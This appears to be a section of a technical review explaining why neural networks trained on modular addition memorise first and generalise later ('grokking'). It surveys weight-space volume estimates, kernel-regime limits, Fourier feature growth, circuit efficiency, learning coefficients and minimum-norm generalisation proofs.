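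### The landscape of a grokking network

In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) measured volumes for modular addition itself, with p = 67, half of the table for training and a one-layer transformer like that of Nanda and colleagues. They estimated the entropy, meaning the logarithm of the volume, for each combination of training loss and held-out accuracy. In a similar earlier study, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) found that typical networks with zero training error were very accurate on a simple task with points arranged in spirals.

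A transformer's weights vary continuously, so the method moves them like particles in a physics simulation instead of flipping their signs. A force pushes them away from combinations of loss and accuracy they have already visited often. The method also keeps the weights within roughly the range that normal training reaches, because otherwise the volume could be infinite. For addition, this took 60 million updates and roughly 6,000 GPU hours.

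At low training loss, most of the volume belonged to networks that generalise. A randomly drawn low-loss network would therefore probably compute the sum, or something close to it, even though a vast number of other tables also fit the training cells. The result was the same for a² + b, which is harder to learn. On a³ + ab² + b, which AdamW failed to learn, the typical low-loss network failed too. Some weight settings reached a held-out accuracy of about 20%, compared with 1.5% for guessing, but they took up little of the volume.

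This strongly supports the volume hypothesis on the task where the count of functions makes generalisation look most hopeless. But it doesn't quite predict how well guess-and-check would do, because guess-and-check accepts any network that gets all the training answers right. A network can do that with a loss just below ln 67, or about 4.2, if it gives the right answer a probability only slightly above 1/67 in every cell. Such networks may generalise much worse than low-loss ones. The measured volumes also depend on where the walls are, and they come from a single random choice of training cells.

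For most of its training, AdamW's networks were not typical of the volume of weights with the same training loss. On the memorising plateau, their held-out accuracy was much lower than typical. With 16 MNIST digits, gradient descent found networks that generalised unusually well among those that fit. On modular addition, it first found networks that generalised unusually badly, and it reached typical ones only after a long delay.

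Zhang and colleagues also looked for an entropy barrier between memorising and generalising, meaning a range of intermediate accuracies with so little volume that a network would rarely pass through it by chance. They found none, and argue that this refutes an earlier claim by Rubin and colleagues that grokking is a first-order phase transition, like water freezing. But Rubin and colleagues had studied two-layer networks on other data, so both results could be right. A map of only loss and accuracy can also hide obstacles, because two networks that match on both may be far apart in weight space, with no easy path between them.

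Zhang and colleagues compare the plateau to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to arrange themselves into a crystal. On their account, AdamW lowers the training loss so quickly that the network gets stuck at a rare kind of weight setting, where the gradients are too small to move it away soon.

In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked how far the weights moved during training on a² + b modulo 67. Over windows of 20 passes through the data, the average movement per layer fell from about 1 to about 0.01 within the first 100 passes, and to about 0.0001 by pass 10,000. They then randomly swapped about 1% of the weights within each layer whenever the path of the weights became nearly straight. This substantially shortened the delay before generalisation, and adding large random noise to the weights had a similar effect. If good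 settings were rare, random disturbances would be unlikely to help, so these results fit the view that AdamW is slow to reach a large region of good settings.

When Zhang and colleagues rescaled the weights after every step to keep their norm ‖w‖ at 30, the accuracy gap between AdamW and the typical network with the same loss nearly closed, though AdamW's accuracy was still slightly lower. Under this restriction, they found no severely memorising networks in their samples.

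However, a network can generalise without small weights. Zhang and colleagues built an optimiser, WanD, from a simplified version of their sampling method. It uses only the training data and has no weight decay. On modular addition, WanD generalised after about 2,000 steps, as AdamW did, but with almost no plateau, and ‖w‖ rose to about 175. They describe WanD as a proof of concept because it is sensitive to its settings and becomes unstable close to generalisation.

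Even after grokking, a trained network can differ from a typical one that gives the same answers. In an experiment in *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), networks that had learned modular arithmetic then had to memorise new, noisy data. Networks sampled from the high-volume region stayed about 95% accurate on the original task, while those trained with AdamW dropped to about 75%. This difference can't be seen beforehand in held-out accuracy.

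### The odds of drawing a language model at random

Nobody can map the whole space of weights for a large network, but researchers can estimate the volume of the region around one trained network where the predictions stay nearly the same. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated that weights drawn from the starting distribution of Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, would land in this region with a probability of about one in 10^360,000,000.

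The method starts at the trained weights, moves in a random direction until the network's predictions have changed by a set amount, and records the distance r. The average of rⁿ over many directions, where n is the number of weights, gives an estimate of the volume of the region in which the predictions change by less than that amount. With 31 million weights, a direction in which the region extends 1% further adds about 10^134,000 times as much to the average, so a few directions that the sample almost certainly misses can dominate it. Scherlis and Belrose correct for this by sampling more often in directions where the predictions change slowly. This raises the estimates, but they say it is still unclear how close these are to the true volume.

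Such a tiny probability is not evidence against the volume hypothesis, because the hypothesis compares networks that fit the data equally well, and those that generalise badly could be rarer still. To test this, Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, once normally and once with an added loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both versions had a low training loss, but the second generalised worse, and by the end of training the volume around it was smaller. This agrees with the hypothesis, but it compares only the volumes around two particular networks and leaves out all the distant weight settings that compute the same functions.

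Scherlis and Belrose distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weaker one. In the strong version, training draws a weight setting w with probability proportional to ρ(w)e^(−L(w)), where ρ is the starting distribution and L is the loss. They think this version is likely false for real networks. Near a minimum, gradient descent shrinks deviations exponentially faster in steep directions than in flat ones, and the resulting spread of the weights generally doesn't match the formula.

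The weaker version applies only between basins, which are regions of weight space from which gradient descent leads to the same area of low loss. In this version, the chance of ending in a basin is proportional to the basin's volume under the starting distribution, regardless of how the weights are distributed inside it. Scherlis and Belrose find this plausible but call for more research on every version.

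### Is the hypothesis a tautology?

Pakman and colleagues call the volume hypothesis circular, which is a fair criticism when the hypothesis is applied to guess-and-check. To say that the networks guess-and-check finds usually generalise because most networks that fit the data do is only to restate the result.

For gradient descent, the hypothesis is not circular, because experiments can contradict it. Once the target, the test inputs and the distribution of weights are fixed, it predicts that a trained network will do about as well as a random network that fits the training data. This prediction failed for 16 MNIST digits with properly scaled starting weights. On modular addition, it holds at the end of training but not during the plateau.

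The objection is stronger on the question of why good networks take up so much volume. With the same transformer and the same walls, most of the low-loss volume belongs to networks that generalise when the rule is a + b, but to networks that fail to generalise when it is a³ + ab² + b. The architecture is identical in both cases, so it can't be responsible for the difference on its own. An explanation also has to include what the sum requires of the weights that the other rule does not.

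Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network computing the sum needs only a sparse subset of its neurons, so the remaining weights can vary freely, whereas memorising constrains many more weights. The same reasoning about spare weights explains simplicity bias, and Zhang and colleagues apply it to networks that fit the data. It explains why networks that compute the sum occupy a large volume, but not why AdamW should begin in the small region where networks memorise.

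## Why does training first memorise the examples and then move to the sum?

For modular addition, most of the low-loss volume belongs to networks that generalise, yet AdamW reaches memorising networks first. A common explanation is that gradient descent has one bias early in training and another later. Lyu and colleagues proved that this can happen on some simpler tasks. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues applied the idea to modular addition in *Why Do You Grok?* (2024).

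### Training with nearly fixed features

A wide network can fit its examples by changing each weight only slightly, because many small changes add up. While the changes are small, each score f depends on them almost linearly:

f(w) ≈ f(w₀) + ∇f(w₀) · (w − w₀)

In this stage, called the kernel regime, the gradient ∇f(w₀) at the starting weights w₀ acts as a fixed list of features for each input, and training changes only how much each feature counts. The kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar the feature lists of two inputs are. A new input's score changes by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs.

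Mohamadi and colleagues studied a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. Averaged over random starting weights, the similarity of two cells depends only on whether they share a row or a column. With p = 113, for example, the right answer for the held-out cell (40, 90) is 17. The training cells most similar to it are those in row 40 and column 90. Each answer occurs only once in a row or column, so none of these cells has the answer 17, and they raise the scores of wrong answers. This would explain why held-out accuracy on the plateau can be lower than chance.

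### The symmetry argument

Better fixed features would not help, as long as the learner treats all symbols alike. The proof by Mohamadi and colleagues has five steps:

1. Write the table as a list of p³ numbers, one for each combination of a, b and c. The number is 1 if c is the answer in cell (a, b), and 0 otherwise. The squares of these numbers add up to p².
2. Rename the symbols. The learner treats them all alike, so its average error on the addition table equals its average error over all renamed versions of it.
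3. Count what the learner can produce. With fixed features, every output is a weighted sum of the same functions, one for each training entry. If the training fraction is r, there are rp³ such functions, so the possible outputs fill at most rp³ of the p³ dimensions.
4. Compare these outputs with the renamed tables. The tables point in so many directions that each dimension captures only about 1/p³ of their squared length on average. Similarly, a plane in ordinary space captures two thirds of the squared length of arrows that point equally in all directions.
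5. Add up the dimensions. The outputs capture a share of about r, plus 1/p for what all the tables have in common, which is that each answer occurs equally often in every row and column.

For a learner with fixed features, the exact limit on the captured share is 1/p + r·e^(2/(p−1)), which is 31.4% for p = 113 and r = 0.3. A lookup table that is right in every training cell and gives all answers the same probability elsewhere would capture 30.6%, so the learner can do hardly any better than memorise. To remove half of the squared error, it would need about 48% of the table, and this fraction stays close to one half however large p is. Networks that change their features can succeed with a fraction that shrinks as p grows.

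The theorem limits squared error, not accuracy. A network that gave the right answer a score of 0.02 and every other answer 0.01 would have a large squared error but get every cell right. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture that a similar limit holds for accuracy.

Their experiments support the link to grokking. The kernel hardly changed before the network had fitted its training cells, and changed greatly afterwards. They saw the same in a transformer trained with AdamW, although nobody has proved that AdamW begins in a kernel regime. When they reduced the size of the starting weights, which makes the features change sooner, the delay between fitting and generalising shrank and eventually disappeared, but training became slower overall. This is stronger evidence than the timing alone, because it shows that changing the starting weights changes the delay.

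### How waves grow from random weights

Any list of p weights is a sum of waves of different frequencies, plus a constant. Each wave has a size and a phase, which is its position along the circle. A random list contains every frequency, whereas the weights of a neuron in a finished Fourier circuit contain mostly one.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) follows this change in a network with 512 hidden neurons, trained on the whole table for p = 23 without weight decay. Each neuron began with all 11 frequencies and ended with one, so gradient descent can produce Fourier features without an explicit penalty on large weights.

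At first the frequencies grow almost independently. While the weights are small, the network gives every answer nearly the same probability, and the neurons have little effect on one another's gradients. Within a neuron, the effects of two different frequencies on each other cancel over the full table. Let u be the size of a wave in the neuron's incoming weights, and v its size in the outgoing weights. In the simplified model that He and colleagues analyse, they grow at the rates

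u′ ≈ 2p · u · v · cos D and v′ ≈ p · u² · cos D

where D measures the mismatch between the two phases. In this network, D is zero when the outgoing phase is twice the incoming one. Training turns the phases towards this alignment, and the waves then grow quickly.

Larger waves also grow disproportionately faster. Once the phases match and the two layers grow in step, the growth rate of u is proportional to u². If two aligned frequencies in the same neuron start at 0.0020 and 0.0022, the smaller is only at 0.020 when the larger reaches 0.22, so a 10% lead has become a factor of 11. In practice the phases differ too, so the frequency that comes to dominate a neuron is usually one that starts with a good phase match, a large size or both. Different neurons start with different random weights and end with different frequencies.

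This analysis starts by splitting the weights into waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the waves from the training data. In row a of the addition table, the answers are the numbers b shifted by a places, and the main terms of the early gradient combine the weights through these shifts. Shifting changes most patterns into something different, but a shifted wave is still a wave of the same frequency, so each frequency reinforces only itself.

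Weight decay adds a threshold. If a wave of size s grows at a rate Cs² and decay shrinks it at a rate λs, it grows only if s is larger than λ/C. With C = 1 and λ = 0.01, a wave that starts at 0.02 grows and one that starts at 0.005 dies out. Wang and colleagues observed that most neurons shrank towards zero, while a few grew and became strongly periodic. They trained on 80% of the table, with random answers in a tenth of the training cells:

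| Weight decay λ | Training cells with right answers | Training cells with random answers | Held-out cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fitted | fitted | 0% |
| 0.0001 | almost all fitted | almost all fitted | almost 100% |
| 0.0005 | fitted | forgotten | generalised well |
| 0.001 | training did not converge | training did not converge | training did not converge |

Moderate weight decay thus made the network drop answers that did not follow the rule, and stronger decay stopped it from learning at all.

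### Is the plateau empty?

Two studies found clear traces of the Fourier circuit in networks that had just finished memorising. A network with strictly fixed features would contain no trace of it at that point.

When He and colleagues trained on 75% of the table with weight decay, the network fitted its training cells after about 2,200 steps. By then each neuron had a dominant frequency but also many weaker ones, because the missing cells had disrupted the cancellation that keeps frequencies apart. Held-out accuracy was about 70%, but only because this network treats (a, b) and (b, a) alike by design. The network was wrong in every cell whose mirror image was also held out. Over roughly the next 8,000 steps, weight decay removed the weaker frequencies, and accuracy rose to about 95%. Accuracy then slowly approached 100% as decay continued to shrink the weights.

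*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) tested whether the early waves are already useful. The networks had 256 hidden neurons and trained on 30% of the table for p = 97. When they first got 99% of the training cells right, their held-out accuracy was 0. Swaroop then replaced each neuron's incoming weights with an ideal square wave and its outgoing weights with an ideal cosine, keeping the dominant frequencies and phases, and accuracy rose to 85%. The same procedure applied to random weights gave an accuracy of about 1/97, so the useful frequencies and phases must have come from training.

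The 85% does not measure how close the memorising network was to the sum, because the replacement removed everything except one wave per neuron and made all the waves equally large. When Swaroop kept the sizes and constants the network had learned, the accuracy at this stage was only 37% to 63%, depending on the share of wrong answers in the training data and the shape of the waves. The method also failed on networks with tanh neurons. Still, the results show that the network in an ordinary AdamW run already contains structure during the plateau, and that much of the later training strengthens and cleans up that structure.

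A weaker form of the kernel account can accommodate this, since a feature change may be small compared with later changes and still contain the right phases. But then a theorem about fixed features cannot describe the whole plateau, and the delay must also depend on how long the remaining memorised part masks the waves.

### What a lookup table costs

Weight decay favours whichever method fits the training cells with smaller weights. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores with small weights. They predicted that as the training set grows, a general rule stays equally efficient, but memorising becomes less efficient because each new example needs its own adjustment.

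We can calculate the difference for a lookup table like the one Gu and colleagues construct, which has one neuron per training cell. Each neuron has two incoming weights of 1 and a constant of −3/2, so it outputs 1/2 in its own cell. An outgoing weight of 2 turns this into a margin of 1. The squares of these four numbers add up to 1 + 1 + 2.25 + 4 = 8.25 per cell.

A network can implement the shared rule with many neurons whose weights are cosine waves of height 1, with the frequencies and phases spread evenly. Each neuron has three lists of 113 weights, and the squares in a wave average 1/2, so one neuron's squared weights sum to about 170. Swaroop calculates that each neuron adds about 0.135 on average to the right answer's score, while the neurons' contributions to the wrong answers' scores nearly cancel. A margin of 1 therefore requires squared weights totalling about 1,240, however many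 training cells there are. Making the waves smaller reduces this total and the margin by the same factor.

| Training cells, p = 113 | Cost of the lookup table | Cost of the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 825 | 1,240 |
| 151 | 1,246 | 1,240 |
| 1,000 | 8,250 | 1,240 |
| 3,830 | 31,598 | 1,240 |

A network can also mix the two methods. With 3,830 training cells, moving 1% of the margin from the lookup table to the rule lowers the lookup table's weight penalty by 316 and raises the rule's by 12, while the training loss stays the same. Weight decay therefore favours each small step towards the rule.

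The crossover at 151 cells is too low for real networks, which can memorise more efficiently by using one neuron for many cells. The toy lookup table also gives zeros in the held-out cells, so even a tiny contribution from the rule would make every answer there correct. In a trained network, the memorised part gives arbitrary scores in those cells, and the rule's contribution has to outweigh them before accuracy rises.

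Varma and colleagues tested their prediction by training networks that contained only one of the two circuits, with different training sets and amounts of weight decay. As the number of examples grew, the memorising circuit needed larger weights to reach the same scores, but the general circuit did not. By their account, a network could end with a mixture of both circuits if the two need weights of nearly equal size to reach the same scores. Of 200 runs with training sets of different sizes, at least six finished with middling held-out accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes or went through several plateaus before they generalised.

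Efficiency explains why the network moves from memorising to the sum, but not how long the move takes. Lyu and colleagues estimate the time for networks with large starting weights. Once such a network has fitted its examples, weight decay of strength λ shrinks the weights roughly as e^(−λt), so shrinking them from a scale of s to 1 takes about (ln s)/λ. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, cite a result of this form for the switch from the kernel solution to one with a large margin. With s = 100 and λ = 0.001, the time is about 4,600 units. Halving the weight decay doubles this time, while doubling the starting weights adds only about 700 units.

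### Training without weight decay

Some networks generalise without weight decay, as in the 2022 division run. Gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss tends by itself towards large margins relative to the size of the weights. But the gradient shrinks roughly as e^(−m) as the margin m grows, so the margin grows only logarithmically with time. Going from a margin of 10 to a margin of 20 takes about 22,000 times as long as reaching 10.

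Mohamadi and colleagues removed this slowdown by dividing each gradient by its length, so that every step had the same size. They kept a penalty on the largest weight, with a strength of only 10⁻²⁰, and the networks still generalised for moduli from 113 to 433. At p = 113, the training set was about 41% of the table. Strong explicit regularisation is therefore unnecessary if the steps don't shrink as the loss falls.

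Steps of fixed length can also change a network while its training loss stays almost constant. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained 20 networks for p = 31 with such steps, using weight decay on the final layer. For the hidden layer, they rescaled the gradient so that it moved the weights by the same amount in each of its independent directions. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90%, while the training loss varied by less than 8% and every training cell stayed correct.

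They also repeatedly fitted a separate final layer to the current features, using only the training cells. This layer reached 90% held-out accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network's own final layer did. The features were therefore good enough for generalisation long before the network made full use of them. In a one-block transformer for p = 89 and p = 113, the training loss rose while held-out accuracy approached 100%.

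These experiments help to separate the bias of gradient descent from that of weight decay. The growth of waves, their alignment and the slow movement towards large margins come from gradient descent on this data. Weight decay removes weak frequencies and reduces large starting weights, and this often determines whether the network generalises within a practical number of steps. The failure without weight decay in Wang and colleagues' experiment is harder to interpret, because a tenth of the training answers were random and the network had to memorise them to keep lowering its loss.

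Results without weight decay also rule out the simplest version of the efficiency account, in which a network generalises because its weights shrink. Networks trained with the WanD optimiser generalised while the norm of their weights rose. Only the version about margin per unit of weight can fit this result, since a network can become more efficient even as its weights grow.

### Do simpler basins win?

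Singular learning theory ranks basins by how quickly their volume shrinks as the allowed loss falls. Near a minimum, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest value is roughly proportional to ε^κ, where κ is the learning coefficient. If a network has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂², the volume is proportional to ε and κ is 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second weight does not affect it and κ is 1/2. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the volume in the second case is about a thousand times larger than in the first, apart from constants.

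If two basins have the same training loss and their coefficients differ by d, Bayesian learning with n examples makes the one with the lower coefficient more probable by a factor of about n^d. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 2, it is about a million times more probable. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) proposes that grokking is a move from a memorising basin to a generalising one with a lower coefficient.

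They trained networks for p = 53 from 100 random starts and estimated κ from the training data alone. It rose to a peak on the plateau, then fell as held-out accuracy increased. The average curvature of the loss, a more familiar measure of how sharp a minimum is, followed a similar course until the networks had generalised, then rose again while κ continued to fall.

The measurements fit the proposal better than the formulas do. For a network with K hidden neurons, Cullen and colleagues derive a coefficient of at most pK/2 for memorising with a frozen first layer, and K(3p − 1)/2 for a typical solution that has learned features. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, these are 27,136 and 80,896, so the formulas give the generalising solution the higher value. The comparison is uneven because the first formula omits the frozen layer's weights.

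Cullen and colleagues also note that a network has a lower coefficient if many of its neurons are redundant. For the coefficient to be below 27,136, the network could have at most 343 distinct neurons. But in their experiments the final coefficient grew in proportion to the width, which they take as evidence against a small solution with spare neurons added. A solution that always uses the same small share of the neurons could explain both the low coefficient and its growth with width, but the experiments don't show that the networks have this form.

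Even a correct ranking of the basins would not explain the delay. The formula for Bayesian learning describes which basin is more probable for a given set of examples, but in grokking the network moves between basins during training while the examples stay fixed. Cullen and colleagues leave the timing to be explained by the dynamics of SGD.

### The same number of examples, but no grokking

In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) split the table for p = 97 so that (a, b) and (b, a) were either both in training or both held out. They kept the network, optimiser, weight decay and number of training cells the same as in a run that grokked. Held-out accuracy stayed low in ten runs with different random splits. Grokking gradually returned as they reduced the share of pairs kept together from 100% towards 70%.

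Neither the optimiser alone nor the number of training cells alone can explain this. The networks also showed sudden spikes in training loss, which some researchers had linked to grokking, and some frequencies stood out weakly in their weights. Neither sign was enough to predict that a network would generalise.

Tian and colleagues explain the failure by how much information the cells carry. A random half of the table contains about 75% of the pairs in at least one order, but the paired half contains only 50%, about as many as a random 29% of the table would. At a similar training fraction, for p = 113, some of the transformers that Opus and Lu trained generalised very late, and others had not generalised when training stopped. The paired networks may therefore have been slow rather than permanently stuck. The result is also consistent with the efficiency account, because a network that treats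 its two inputs alike can store both orders of a pair with the same weights, which makes memorising more efficient. Measuring how efficiently networks memorise each kind of split would test this explanation.

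## Can it be proved that small-weight networks fitting the data compute the sum?

Weight decay and long training both tend to raise the margin relative to the size of the weights. If every network at the end of this process had to compute the sum, training would be certain to generalise eventually. Mathematicians have proved parts of this for an idealised end state, the minimum-norm solution, in which the weights are as small as possible while every training cell has a margin of at least 1.

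The proofs mostly concern homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies every score by c^L for some fixed L. For a ReLU network without biases, L is the number of layers. Scaling up the weights can therefore raise the margin without changing any answer, so a fair comparison uses the normalised margin, which is the margin divided by ‖w‖^L. The network with the largest normalised margin, scaled so that its margin is 1, has the smallest weight norm of all networks with margin at least 1, so "maximum-margin" and "minimum-norm" describe the same networks.

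### Why gradient descent tends towards large margins

A classifier with two weights answers yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. Its training examples are the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the right answer to both is yes. The weights (5, 0.5) fit both examples but give the held-out input (−1, 2) a score of −4, so the classifier answers no. With cross-entropy, the gradient has size 0.007 for w₁ and 0.38 for w₂, so w₂ grows much faster. Once w₂ exceeds half of w₁, the held-out answer changes to yes, although both training answers were already right. The two weights eventually become nearly equal, which gives the largest margin for their size.

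Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved the general result for linear classifiers in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017). If some linear classifier fits the data, the weights grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin solution. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended part of this to neural networks under three conditions:

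- The network is homogeneous, which excludes biases.
- The loss has an exponential tail, as cross-entropy does.
- At some point in training, the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is right.

From that point on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, and any limiting direction of the weights satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the minimum-norm problem. Roughly, this means that no small change could shrink the weights, to first order, without violating a margin requirement. The KKT conditions guarantee the minimum-norm solution for a linear classifier but not for a deeper network, and Lyu and Li note that one can easily construct cases in which gradient descent misses the largest margin.

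Progress is slow because the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. When Lyu and Li trained an image classifier on MNIST with a constant learning rate, the normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the normalised margin reached about 0.0012 and the training loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

For ReLU networks, the theorem covers only training with infinitely small steps. It doesn't cover transformers, whose attention isn't homogeneous, or AdamW. Mohamadi and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Xie and Li that if AdamW uses all the data at every step and converges, it ends at a KKT point of a problem that limits the size of the largest weight instead of the sum of squared weights. So the sense in which the final weights are "small" depends on the optimiser.

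Weight decay gives another reason to study these solutions. Wei and colleagues proved that as the penalty on a homogeneous network's weights weakens, the normalised margin of the network that minimises the penalised loss approaches the maximum. This holds for any norm of the weights, but training may not reach that minimum.

### Maximum-margin networks use waves

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, worked out what a maximum-margin network for modular addition looks like. Their networks have one hidden layer and no biases, and each neuron squares its input. For the cell (a, b), a neuron adds (u_a + v_b)² × w_c to the score of answer c, where u, v and w are lists of p weights and p is the modulus. The modulus is an odd prime, the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons (448 for p = 113), and the training set is the whole table.

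Under these assumptions, every maximum-margin network uses Fourier features. In each active neuron, u, v and w are cosine waves of the same frequency, and the phase of w is the sum of the phases of u and v. Each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies occurs in at least one neuron.

The square explains why each neuron has a single frequency. Since (u_a + v_b)² = u_a² + v_b² + 2u_a v_b, only the last term combines the two inputs. A neuron's contribution to the margin, averaged over the table, is a sum over frequencies. Each term in that sum is a product of three wave sizes, one each from u, v and w. If a neuron divides a fixed sum of squares equally between two frequencies, each wave shrinks by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2√2, so the two products add up to 71% of what a single frequency would give.

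The network as a whole does best when it uses every frequency, because the margin depends on the highest-scoring wrong answer. When all frequencies have equal strength, every wrong answer gets the same score, as in the p = 5 example of the Fourier circuit.

The result also depends on how one measures the weights. Morwani and colleagues take the length of each neuron's weights (the square root of their summed squares) and add up the cubes of these lengths. A neuron's output also grows with the cube of this length, so replacing one neuron with two equal, smaller ones that have the same total output leaves the measure unchanged. The usual sum of squares would be 26% larger for the two neurons than for the original. The theorem therefore doesn't predict how many frequencies appear under ordinary weight decay. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained with ordinary weight decay used five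 of the 56 frequencies.

In experiments with the matching penalty, the margin approached the calculated maximum, and nearly all of each neuron's weights were concentrated at one frequency. In ReLU networks with the ordinary penalty, the strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90% of the squared size of a neuron's input weights. The same squaring network can also fit the whole table with weights that mix many frequencies, though with a smaller margin, so the architecture alone doesn't force this outcome.

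The training set in this theorem is the whole table, so the theorem explains the method a network uses, not its success on cells it hasn't seen. *Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023), a plain-language account of the work, explicitly sets aside why grokking occurs.

### A data requirement for networks with bounded weights

Mohamadi and colleagues proved a result about held-out cells for the same type of squaring network. They assume that no weight exceeds a fixed size and that the number of neurons is at most a constant multiple of p. With high probability over n randomly drawn training cells,

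error ≤ (share of training cells with a margin below p) + Õ(√(p^(5/3)/n))

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. If every training cell has a margin of at least p, a training set somewhat larger than p^(5/3) is enough. As p grows, this is a shrinking share of the p² cells, whereas a network in the kernel regime needs a fixed share to achieve a low squared error.

The proof uses the fact that when the weights are small and the margins large, a little random noise in the weights doesn't change the training answers. The exact weights then matter less, so the effective number of hypotheses is smaller. To show that the conditions are not too strict, Mohamadi and colleagues constructed a Fourier network with 8p neurons that computes the sum with a margin of p and has no weight larger than 1.

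The growth rate agrees well with experiments. The thresholds that Gu and colleagues measured for moduli from 47 to 211 are all between 1.07 and 1.19 times p^(5/3). This could be a coincidence, since they tested only four moduli and used ReLU networks with ordinary weight decay.

The bound is much weaker as a guarantee for a particular table. Even if the hidden factor were only 1, the bound would allow an error of 83% for p = 113 and 3,830 training cells. Guaranteeing an error below 10% would take 100 × p^(5/3) cells, which is fewer than the whole table contains only when p exceeds a million.

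Mohamadi and colleagues also analysed a version in which each example is labelled by whether a given number c is the sum of a and b, and the network minimises squared error. Slightly more than p² of the p³ possible examples are then enough, a share of about 1/p. But the bound contains the factor (ln n)³, which is already about 845 when n = 113², so it too guarantees nothing at this size.

Neither theorem proves that gradient descent finds a network that meets the conditions. Mohamadi and colleagues ran experiments with a tiny penalty on the largest weight, and that weight didn't grow with p, which supports the assumption. Lyu and Li's theorem can't replace this evidence, because it concerns the sum of squared weights and guarantees only a KKT point.

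### A theorem about every minimum-norm solution

In October 2026, Gu and colleagues proved a result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, no biases and a separate list of weights for each symbol in each of the two input positions. They measured the norm using ordinary squared weights. For any fixed training fraction and any target accuracy below 100%, the probability that every minimum-norm solution reaches the target on the held-out cells tends to 1 as the table grows.

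One training set can have many minimum-norm solutions, and these may give different outputs on the held-out cells. The theorem covers every one of them, so it doesn't depend on which one training would reach.

It applies to the table of any finite abelian group. Such a group is a finite set with an operation that has the basic properties of addition: order and grouping don't matter, there is a zero, and every element has a negative. Examples are addition modulo any whole number, prime or not, and the bit-by-bit addition of strings. Shuffling the names of the symbols makes no difference, because it reorders the lists of weights without changing their size.

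### A cheap network for the whole table

The proof begins with a network that computes the entire table using small weights. Let q be the number of symbols and N = q² the number of cells. Gu and colleagues define J as the size of a network's output weights multiplied by the nuclear norm of the combined weights before them. The nuclear norm is a measure of a matrix's size that tends to be low when the matrix is built from a few patterns, such as waves. For a given J, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is 3J^(2/3), so minimising one also minimises the other.

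The nuclear norm appears because the network multiplies two blocks of weights together before the hidden neurons. This may also help explain why Pearce and colleagues' 24-neuron network generalised only when they wrote a block of weights as a product of two matrices. Weight decay on the two factors then favours blocks with few patterns.

The cheap network is an explicit version of the Fourier circuit:

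1. Choose about log q frequencies such that the average cosine is at most 0.42 for every wrong answer, while it is 1 for the right one. A random choice works with positive probability, so a suitable set must exist.
2. Compute the products of sines and cosines from the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. A few ReLU neurons approximate each square by straight segments.
3. Combine the products into scores, scaled so that the right answer leads every wrong one by between 1 and 9.

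This Fourier network has norm O(q√log q), meaning at most a constant times q√log q for large q. The norm of a lookup table with one neuron per training cell grows as q^(5/2). The Fourier network fits the whole table of sums, so it fits any training set drawn from it, and no minimum-norm solution for that training set can have a larger norm.

### Counting the ways to be badly wrong

Suppose that a minimum-norm solution is wrong in a substantial share of the cells. Multiplying its scores by nine and subtracting those of the Fourier network gives another table of scores with a small norm. In every training cell, the right answer still scores at least as high as any other, because nine times the solution's margin of at least 1 is at least as large as the Fourier network's lead of at most 9. In every held-out cell where the solution was wrong, some wrong answer now leads by at least 1. The remaining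 step is to show that such a table almost never exists.

The error region of a table that a small-weight network can compute is the set of cells where the table is clearly wrong. A random training set is very unlikely to miss a large region chosen in advance. With q = 113 and a training fraction of 30%, a region covering 10% of the table has 1,277 cells, and the chance that all of them are held out is below 0.7^1,277, or about 10⁻¹⁹⁸.

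However, a 113 × 113 table has 2^12,769 sets of cells, or about 10^3,844. If any set could be an error region, some would always escape, since the held-out cells themselves form such a set. Gu and colleagues show that cheap tables have far fewer possibilities. A small sample of neurons approximates any cheap network closely in most cells, so roughly q^(3/2) numbers, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to describe it. The error regions therefore fall into only exp(o(N)) groups, where o(N) stands for a quantity that grows more slowly than N. A random training set misses nearly all of the region for a given group with probability at most e^(−cN), where c is a positive constant. Multiplying the two gives

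P(some cheap table fits the training cells but is badly wrong) ≤ e^(o(N)) × e^(−cN) → 0

Gu and colleagues list the groups before choosing the training cells. This order is essential because a minimum-norm solution depends on the training cells, so the set of cells it gets wrong isn't fixed in advance.

As with guess-and-check, the argument multiplies the number of bad candidates by the chance that each one fits the data. A vast number of bad candidates fit if we count all functions, but probably none does if we count only low-norm functions, because so few of those are bad. The reason for considering only low-norm functions has to come from how training works, since the count doesn't provide one.

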